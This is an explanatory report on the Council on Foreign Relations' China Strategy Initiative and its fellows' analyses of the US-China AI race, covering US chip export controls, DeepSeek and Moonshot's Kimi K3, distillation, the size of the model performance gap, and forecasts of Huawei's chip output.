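# The Council on Foreign Relations' China Strategy Initiative and its work on the US-China AI race

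## What the initiative is and who speaks for it

The China Strategy Initiative is a research programme on US policy toward China at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. Rush Doshi, a political scientist and former White House official, directs it. The programme covers trade, defence, hacking and other subjects, but much of its recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The initiative's fellows and their CFR colleagues write about whether those restrictions work, how Chinese firms cope with them, and whether the two rivals could still agree to limit AI's risks.

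CFR, founded in 1921, is a membership organisation and think tank that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In *Living Our Values*, CFR says that it refuses money from foreign governments and does not let companies fund research projects, though it does have corporate members. It also says that it takes no institutional positions on policy, so views on selling chips to China belong to its named fellows, who do not always agree.

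### The launch and the four questions

CFR launched the initiative in Washington on 24 June 2024 with a morning of talks, listed in its agenda, *China Strategy Initiative Launch* (2024). Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, gave the keynote address on US strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The last session was a conversation with two National Security Council officials about AI, national security and China.

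Doshi gave the reason for the project in his opening remarks, which appear in the transcript of CFR's *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*. The United States had never faced a challenge like competition with China, he said, and CFR wanted to bring together Americans from across the political spectrum to meet it. He promised new analysis, detailed policy recommendations and meetings of experts. CFR's *China Strategy* page sets out four questions, each with its own programme:

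- What does China think? Inside China studies developments within the country.
- What does China do? China 360° draws on fellows from across CFR to follow China's activities abroad and how other countries respond.
- How should the United States compete? The China Policy Accelerator produces policy recommendations, including domestic ones such as repairing the defence industry and protecting infrastructure from cyberattack.
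- How should we manage competition? The Global China Forum hosts conversations among experts from the United States, China and other countries.

CFR has changed its approach to the first question since the launch. It originally assigned the question to an "Open-Source Observatory" that would collect, digitise and translate Chinese-language material for the public. Chip controls fit most naturally under the third question, and talks on AI risk under the fourth.

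### The people

Doshi is CFR's C.V. Starr senior fellow for Asia studies. From 2021 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for China and Taiwan on President Biden's National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. CFR's profile *Rush Doshi* credits him with drafting the administration's China strategy. For five months he also coordinated the US side of the negotiations that launched AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United Kingdom.

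Chris McGuire, senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, is the initiative's specialist on chips. He was the NSC's deputy senior director for technology and national security from 2022 to 2024, and earlier the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control. According to CFR's profile *Chris McGuire*, he crafted and implemented all of the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls, which forbid or require a licence for selling listed technology to listed countries or firms. That work gives him unusual knowledge of the controls he assesses, but also a stake in their success.

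Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the Maurice R. Greenberg senior fellow for China studies, is an academic who works on political economy and finance and wrote a book on how the Communist Party uses sovereign funds. CFR's profile *Zongyuan Zoe Liu* lists no US government service. The other three fellows have all worked for the US government. Adam Segal, who runs CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy programme, was a senior adviser in the State Department's cyber bureau from April 2023 to June 2024, according to CFR's profile *Adam Segal*. Michael Horowitz, senior fellow for technology and innovation and a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for emerging capabilities, according to CFR's profile *Michael C. Horowitz*. Jessica Brandt, senior fellow for technology and national security, led the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center,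 including during the 2024 election, according to CFR's profile *Jessica Brandt*.

Not all of these people work for the initiative, and it isn't always clear who does. McGuire does, since CFR described his research on AI, semiconductors and export controls as part of the initiative when it announced his appointment. Segal and Horowitz are on the initiative's list of experts, but Segal has his own programme and CFR hired Horowitz partly to contribute to it. A proposal by Matthew Ferren, Segal and Doshi for countering Chinese hacking is clearly part of the initiative's work, because the initiative features it on its page.

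Liu's connection to the initiative is unclear. Her CFR profile does not mention it, and she is missing from the list of experts. But McGuire is missing too, so Liu's absence is weak evidence. It is safest to describe her as a CFR fellow whose work on China is relevant to the initiative's questions, and to treat her articles as CFR work rather than the initiative's own. The same goes for Brandt.

### Doshi and Campbell's case for "allied scale"

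The general strategy behind much of this comes from "Underestimating China", an essay by Campbell and Doshi published in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 2025. They argued that many in Washington were making a dangerous mistake by concluding that a weakened China might never overtake the United States. They warned that if America goes it alone, "the contest for the next century will be China's ..." (quoted in the summary by Foreign Affairs, 2025).

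Their argument depends on the difference between size and scale. Many large countries never become great powers. Doshi told the podcast ChinaTalk that scale is the ability to turn size into results. A big home market lets manufacturers cut their costs and undersell smaller rivals abroad. Britain industrialised first but lost its lead in this way once Germany and the United States applied the same methods from a larger base. Its share of world manufacturing fell by half between 1870 and 1910. The US share has also halved, from roughly 30 percent to 15 in about twenty years, while China's has risen from 6 percent to nearly 32.

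Doshi supports this with many comparisons. He says China makes thirteen times as much steel as the United States, twenty times as much cement and three times as many cars, and generates twice as much electricity. Some of his figures are imprecise. He told ChinaTalk that China's shipbuilding capacity is about 200 times America's, but put it at roughly 500 times in a lecture that Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarised in *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026). He also told ChinaTalk that the ratio for warships alone is only three. His argument still holds, but the larger figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

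Doshi accepts that China is ageing, indebted and slowing down, but argues that these problems may come too late to matter. By his figures, China will not reach Japan's current ratio of dependants to workers until 2050, and its total debt, about 300 percent of GDP, is close to the American level. He also thinks that comparing the two economies in dollars overstates the relative size of the US economy, because the dollar is strong. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, China's economy is 25 to 30 percent larger than America's. The only path to Chinese failure he takes seriously is a botched succession after Xi Jinping, and he does not think the United States should count on it.

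Since the United States cannot match China alone, Campbell and Doshi want it to pool capacity with its allies. The coalition Doshi proposes in *Balancing a Bigger China* includes the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand. Together with the United States, it has more than twice China's defence spending and GDP at purchasing power parity, and about half of world manufacturing, compared with China's third. Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders would help rebuild the US Navy, and Taiwanese chipmakers would build more factories in the United States. The partners would share a tariff wall and export controls. They would also adopt an "economic Article 5", a promise modelled on NATO's defence clause to respond together when China puts economic pressure on any of them.

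These totals assume that the partners will act together, which is the weakest part of the case. Doshi called the advantage "entirely theoretical" in the Stanford lecture. Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rated seven US allies on their capacity and will to help with eight parts of China policy, including keeping leading-edge technology out of Chinese hands, in *Legacy or Liability?*, a Carnegie Endowment study. They welcome Campbell and Doshi's attention to economics and technology, but object that allies are sovereign states whose interests only partly match America's. Japan can help in all eight areas, but South Korea is reluctant to use its economic or military power against China, and Germany's car industry has invested heavily there. To win such governments over, Washington could promise them more military protection than its own interests justify, and an ally could then pull it into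 a war.

Doshi replies that alliances have survived serious shocks before, including the Iraq war, and that Washington should start with small projects and offer a bargain in which allies invest in American industry in return for access to American technology and markets. The history offers some reassurance that trust can recover, but less that allies' interests will align with Washington's. A German carmaker with factories in China has the same reasons to resist a tariff wall whoever is president. The bargain is the better answer, though nobody has yet tried it at close to the scale the strategy needs. Export controls show, on a small scale, how hard it is to get allies to agree. Some US senators want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to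 block China from indirect access* (2026).

Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, accept Campbell and Doshi's advice about allies but question their diagnosis. They argue that the pair measure China's capabilities but neglect its aims. Scobell and He conclude from official Chinese documents that Beijing cares most about keeping the Party in power at home, and they warn that planning only for the worst case could help bring it about.

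### Chips, compute and open weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but a company with millions of users does it around the clock.

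Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. US export rules limit these chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move on and off the chip per second, matters most for running a model, because the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory as it produces an answer.

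Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to fit under US limits. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,400, compared with nearly 16,000 for the H200, but it keeps more than 80 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth. This makes it a poor chip for training models but a rather good one for running them.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models of this kind. Users still need chips to run them, but the chips can be in another country. For example, a Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. US officials call this remote access.

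### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the limits. Nvidia then brings out the H20 to comply with them.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration says that it will not enforce the rule.
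- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect bans the chip there.
- July 2025: The government reverses course, and Nvidia announces that it will receive licences for the H20.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China.
- 15 November 2026: BIS releases a rule on remote access, which, BIS (2026) said, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. It takes effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries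 under a US arms embargo. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

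## Case studies of Chinese AI firms and state policy

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that began as a project of a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released a free chatbot app built on R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 performed about as well as the models behind ChatGPT, and DeepSeek said it had needed far less compute. US technology stocks fell, and Nvidia briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. Some commentators argued that if a Chinese firm could build such a model without the best American chips, US export controls had failed.

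In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) gathered the views of six CFR fellows that same week. Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist-in-residence, thought scarcity had probably made DeepSeek more inventive. Its engineers lacked the most powerful Nvidia chips, so they reprogrammed the hardware they had at a low level to get around its limited bandwidth. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, without human intervention. Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy, argued that most countries want cheap AI that works now, and warned that the United States could make China the leading supplier by forcing Chinese developers to economise. Sebastian Mallaby had dined with machine learning scientists, who were excited that R1 had learned from model-generated reasoning problems, since good training material had been running short.

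Horowitz thought American firms still led, but that their advantage from being first might be small because DeepSeek could build on open models and on the outputs of closed ones. He said export controls "generally just buy you time". Doshi distinguished between "downplayers", who thought DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips, and "hypers", who thought it had innovated its way around the controls. He thought DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in enforcement, and that the facts might eventually support the case for stronger controls.

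Segal told Froman that R1 had stirred national pride in China. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal* (2025), he said that the widely quoted cost of $6 million covered only the last stage of training, and that analysts put the whole investment at about $1.3 billion. DeepSeek probably had some 50,000 Nvidia chips, he said. Its advance in model design was real, but its chief executive had named chips as the firm's biggest constraint. Segal thought it was too early to judge the export controls on chips.

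If DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, scarcity explains less of its ingenuity than Elbaum suggested. How much less depends on which chips they were, and nobody outside the company knew.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's next big release, V4, came in April 2026 and caused much less alarm. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt (2026) agreed that it trailed the best American models. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in its technical paper. McGuire called this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead, though seven months is longer than DeepSeek's own range.

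McGuire concluded that export controls were working. DeepSeek had designed V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, but US officials said it had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek had named the training chips in its paper on the earlier V3 model but did not do so in the V4 paper. It also admitted that it could not offer the strongest version of V4 to most customers because it lacked the chips. This admission is McGuire's best evidence, since it comes from the company and runs against its commercial interest. He also credited DeepSeek with making V4 able to take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, with a fraction of the compute V3 would have needed.

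Horowitz thought the performance gap was "the wrong question". V4 was open-weight and cost no more than a quarter as much as its American competitors. Countries in the Global South may prefer a cheap model that is good enough, and developers already downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Duffy had predicted something like this fifteen months earlier.

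The fellows grew more critical of training AI models on a rival's outputs. In 2025 Segal said the practice broke OpenAI's terms of use but was common in the field. In 2026 Horowitz called it an "enormous" theft of intellectual property, and Brandt proposed imposing financial sanctions on the firms responsible and adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

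Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest models any Chinese developer had released. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with Froman, McGuire said that K3 was probably the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, and that China was staying six to eight months behind the United States by "exploiting every avenue available". K3 was not especially cheap. It is too big for an ordinary computer, so users must run it in the cloud on specialised chips, and American firms make almost all of these chips.

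McGuire also repeated the White House's account that Moonshot had built K3 with banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models, but he left out the word "likely" from the claim about the chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had accessed Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

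The accusation about data involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheap because the owner of the stronger model has already paid to teach it to answer well. American labs distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model breaks the competitor's terms of service, and US officials call that an attack.

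McGuire thinks that distillation replaces only part of training. He doesn't say which part, but given how models are usually built, copying another model's answers is probably most useful late in training, when the developer is teaching the model to write code or follow instructions. It does little to replace the costly first stage, when the model learns from ordinary text, or the chips needed to serve customers. So McGuire would cut Chinese firms off from American compute, making them struggle with the stages they can't copy, rather than try to stop every act of distillation.

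The public evidence that Moonshot distilled American models is suggestive but thin. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes like Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model. But a model could pick up both habits from the Claude-written text that is all over the internet. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July. Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which left about five weeks, too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch but perhaps enough to add distilled data at the end.

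Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, a Chinese news article, that Moonshot's head of enterprise business denied K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot that September of distilling models on a wide scale. These accounts are compatible if Moonshot distilled heavily and also did original engineering, which is roughly McGuire's view.

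### How far behind Chinese models are

McGuire's figure of six to eight months is at the long end of recent estimates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a broad index of tests and the day a company published the weights of a model that matched it. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

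In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found that the gap was twice that long in October. Their index covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

Much of the difference comes from what the tests cover. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on Epoch's general index. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But the gap isn't always larger in cybersecurity. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February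 in cyber skills.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the tests, since they can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer than any of these figures.

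McGuire drew partly on *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI, which he cites for a gap of about six months in cyber skills. The assessment describes a large difference but gives no figure in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. K3's overall cyber score is based only on those 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the scores of other models.

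McGuire's range therefore fits cybersecurity and private tests, but it is too long for general ability as measured by public tests, where the gap is closer to three to four months. All the gaps may also be a weaker measure of independent Chinese ability than they seem, because a company that learns from its rival's outputs can stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

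### What one model can reveal about controls

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, as DeepSeek's R1 did with the idea that Chinese firms could not build a competitive model under US export controls. Cases can also show where a policy hurts. DeepSeek and Moonshot both found enough chips to train a leading model but ran short when customers arrived. DeepSeek could not serve V4 to most customers, and Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions within days of K3's launch because demand was close to the limit of its computing cluster.

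Measuring the effect of export controls requires knowing where Chinese AI would be without them, which no single model can show. This is why people interpret similar results in opposite ways. Critics in 2025 concluded from a small gap between US and Chinese models that the controls had failed. McGuire argued in 2026 that the gap's persistence showed the controls worked and its small size showed they had loopholes, a view that is hard to test because almost any gap would fit it.

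Trends are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. McGuire had suggested in April that the overall gap might be widening. Even a clear trend could have several causes, including distillation, better engineering and the Chinese state's support for its AI industry.

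### China's industrial policy for AI

Industrial policy is state action to build up chosen industries through funding, targets, procurement and protection. Beijing applies it to every layer of the AI stack, from energy and chips to cloud data centres, models and applications. In *Full Stack* (2025), Kyle Chan and colleagues at the think tank RAND expected this policy to speed up China's progress, particularly through support for research, talent, subsidised compute and applications.

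A lot of the money goes through state investment funds. China set up its main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. The fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, roughly a third of it from six large state-owned banks. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025.

Liu's book *Sovereign Funds* (2023) helps explain how the state can raise such sums. It describes how the Party turned China's foreign-exchange reserves into investment capital, first to rescue state banks through a company called Central Huijin and later to create a sovereign wealth fund. Huijin still holds large stakes in the biggest of those banks, so the state has influence over far more capital than its budget contains. Liu has published little on AI, and applying her account to the chip fund is an inference.

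Local governments carry out much of the policy. Cities compete for AI firms with investment, cheap premises and vouchers for computing time. This spreads money quickly but can waste it. "China's Real Economic Crisis", Liu's 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that when Beijing names a priority industry, local governments all invest in it at once, which leads to too much capacity, falling prices and debt. The same could easily happen with AI data centres.

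The state also pushes firms toward Chinese chips, as with V4 and Huawei, and wants the rest of the economy to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Segal had discussed adoption in his podcast, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general technology such as electricity changes national power mainly by spreading through a country's economy. Segal added that chips also matter for the spread of AI.

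DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for state planning. Segal noted that Beijing had expected Huawei to beat the export controls, but the surprise came from a hedge fund that let young engineers follow their own ideas. The state took more interest after R1 succeeded. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the lab then came under enormous political pressure and still had no clear path to profit, while its rivals Z.ai and MiniMax went public and expanded abroad.

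### Liu on imposing controls and then relaxing them

Liu made her main argument about chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, after Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025. She wrote that the decision undid what Trump had started in his first term, when the US government cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components and barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. Her argument appears alongside pieces by McGuire and Horowitz, who also opposed the decision.

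She thinks the reversal did more harm than the sales alone. Restrictions had already pushed China to become more self-reliant, build its own system of export controls and study America's economic weak points. Relaxing them then taught Beijing that Washington backs down under pressure, so it will take future threats less seriously. Sales won't keep China dependent either, because Beijing "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". Since trust between the two governments has collapsed, a truce over chips won't end the rivalry. She concludes that the United States gave China the chance to learn, adapt and eventually compete on nearly equal terms.

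Part of this is an argument against export controls, because if they speed up Chinese self-reliance, the harm they do grows with time. Segal saw some of this happening. Chinese professors who once looked down on business were under heavy pressure to help companies, and state laboratories were building links with industry. But the effect of the controls is easy to overstate, because Beijing already wanted its own chips when it set up the Big Fund, eight years before the 2022 chip restrictions.

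The stronger argument is against reversing the export controls. Once controls have pushed China to invest in its own chips, lifting them would let it keep its new programmes and get American chips as well. DeepSeek's V4 shows how this could work, if US officials are right that the company trained the model on Nvidia chips and then adapted it to run on Huawei's. Companies that own Nvidia chips mostly learn to build better models and software, however, because owning the chips doesn't teach them how to manufacture their own.

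Liu's argument is therefore best read as a case against imposing controls that Washington isn't prepared to keep. McGuire, by contrast, objects to the H200 sales because they would give China too much compute. If China bought only a few H200s, his concern would mostly disappear, but Liu's would remain because Beijing would still have seen Washington back down. Washington has since tightened its controls again with its November 2026 rule on remote access, which gives Chinese firms another reason to prepare for losing American chips, whatever the current rules allow.

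## Forecasts of chip production and the dispute over export controls

McGuire's case against the H200 sales depends on how little compute China can produce for itself. On 15 December 2025, a week after Trump announced the sales, McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce at most about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this percentage would keep falling.

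### How the forecast works

McGuire multiplied the quality of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips by the number each company makes. He measured quality by total processing performance (TPP), using the roadmaps both companies published in 2025. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C. He projected that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027, because Nvidia releases a better chip every year and Huawei has stalled. The two chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C, and the company did not expect to beat Nvidia's H200 until it released the Ascend 960 in late 2027.

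McGuire attributes this to manufacturing. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced chipmaking tools out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is limited to a 7-nanometre process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. He thinks the weaker chips of 2026 could mean that SMIC is struggling even with that process. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he also mentioned a more benign explanation: the 910C packages two processors together, and its successor may have only one.

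Quantity is harder to estimate. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his median case and doubled it for his high case. For Nvidia, he used chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips, and assumed growth of 50 percent a year.

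| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips (median case) | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's chips (high case) | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | under 3% | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | not stated | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | about 1% | 4 million | about 2% |

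A rough check for 2025 gives similar results. Count a 910C as 1. A chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, such as the H200, is then worth about 1.25, because the 910C has 80 percent of its TPP. A chip from the newer Blackwell generation is worth 5. About 20 percent of Nvidia's output was Hopper and 80 percent Blackwell, so:

- Nvidia: (0.9 million × 1.25) + (3.6 million × 5) = 19.1 million
- Huawei, median case: 0.4 million ÷ 19.1 million = 2.1 percent
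- Huawei, high case: 0.8 million ÷ 19.1 million = 4.2 percent

Both shares are a little lower than McGuire's, probably because only the best Blackwell chips are worth 5. If the average Blackwell chip is worth 4, the shares are 2.6 and 5.2 percent. Either way, Huawei's output would have to be many times higher than anyone has estimated to change the conclusion.

### What the forecast leaves out

The forecast uses the performance that manufacturers advertise. McGuire says real tests would make Huawei look worse, and cites DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an Nvidia chip. He identifies that chip as the H100 in the body of the report and as the H200 in an appendix. The H200 has more memory bandwidth, so the two comparisons aren't interchangeable. He also uses the figure to show that the H200 is better for training, but Tom's Hardware, a technology news site,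 describes it as a measure of inference. These discrepancies don't affect the headline shares, which are calculated without the 60 percent figure.

McGuire also counts only two companies. He estimates that adding Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, would raise the Chinese total by about 12 percent, while adding Google would raise the American total by 34 percent. Leaving both out makes China look slightly stronger than it is.

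The number of chips is a bigger problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, also made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. These are enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its recent chips contain these processors, so it is hard to estimate from Huawei's sales how many SMIC can make. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought the bottleneck in 2025 was high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024.

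Most importantly, forecasts of Chinese chip production leave out the chips that Chinese firms imported earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be six or seven times what Chinese firms can use. McGuire forecasts that Nvidia will produce 50 to 100 times as much compute as Huawei that year. McGuire's forecast compares only production, so Rhodium's is the better guide to how much compute Chinese AI developers can use.

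### Huawei's output in 2026

The evidence so far supports McGuire on quantity. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, says Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. McGuire assumed 500,000 Ascend 950s in his median case for 2026 and a million in his high case. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a commentary in The Dossier attacking the controls, says Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. That 60 percent increase is slower than the growth in chip numbers that McGuire assumed.

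His forecast of chip quality looks less secure. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters. If Huawei meets this schedule, it could have a chip better than the H200 in early 2027 rather than at the end of the year. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

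Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence that Huawei is catching up, because Nvidia has sold so little there.

Huang, by contrast, has said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the data show this is false and that US policy encourages such claims. If Washington lets American firms sell any chip slightly better than China's best, they gain by exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but McGuire has a stake in the controls he helped write. His argument is stronger because it relies mainly on the companies' own roadmaps and Huang's production figure.

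### Three million H200s

McGuire then asked what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Three million H200s have about as much computing power as 3.75 million 910Cs. Even in the high case, Huawei's output in 2026 would be equivalent to fewer than two million 910Cs. The 2026 sales would roughly triple the compute China could add that year, and would provide more than China could produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies split the three million chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one data centre, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

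The chipmakers did want to sell on this scale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that they had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, for chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's share included 75,000 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

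But BIS marked these approvals "Approved, not shipped". In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold China any H200s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS confirmed some purchases but said there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026). Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences.

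*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment reply that names both McGuire and Doshi, came closer to predicting what happened. Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips China could buy mattered far more than the type, and that Trump might follow a big announcement with only a trickle of exports. He cited an estimate that unrestricted sales would cut the US lead in installed AI compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and five times. Selling a couple of hundred thousand chips would leave most of that lead intact. McGuire had also said that small numbers of chips would matter much less, so the two mainly disagreed about what the administration would do.

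It isn't clear why so few chips have arrived. Washington attached conditions in January 2026, including independent testing and a cap at half the volume sold to American customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Beijing has also held back from buying. When China refused the weaker H20 in 2025, McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. His explanation looked right when Trump approved the H200, but much less so after a year in which China bought few of those either. Rhodium thinks Beijing is giving up American chips to become self-reliant, which is closer to Liu's view.

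### Which layer of the AI stack to protect

The Trump administration's main argument for selling chips was that the world, including China, should depend on American technology. Doshi responded at a press briefing the day after the announcement, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing*. He said this was a bit like wanting the nuclear revolution to run on an "American uranium stack" and therefore spreading highly enriched uranium around the world. He accepted that AI is not a nuclear weapon, but argued that a country should be careful about exporting the layer that makes all the others possible.

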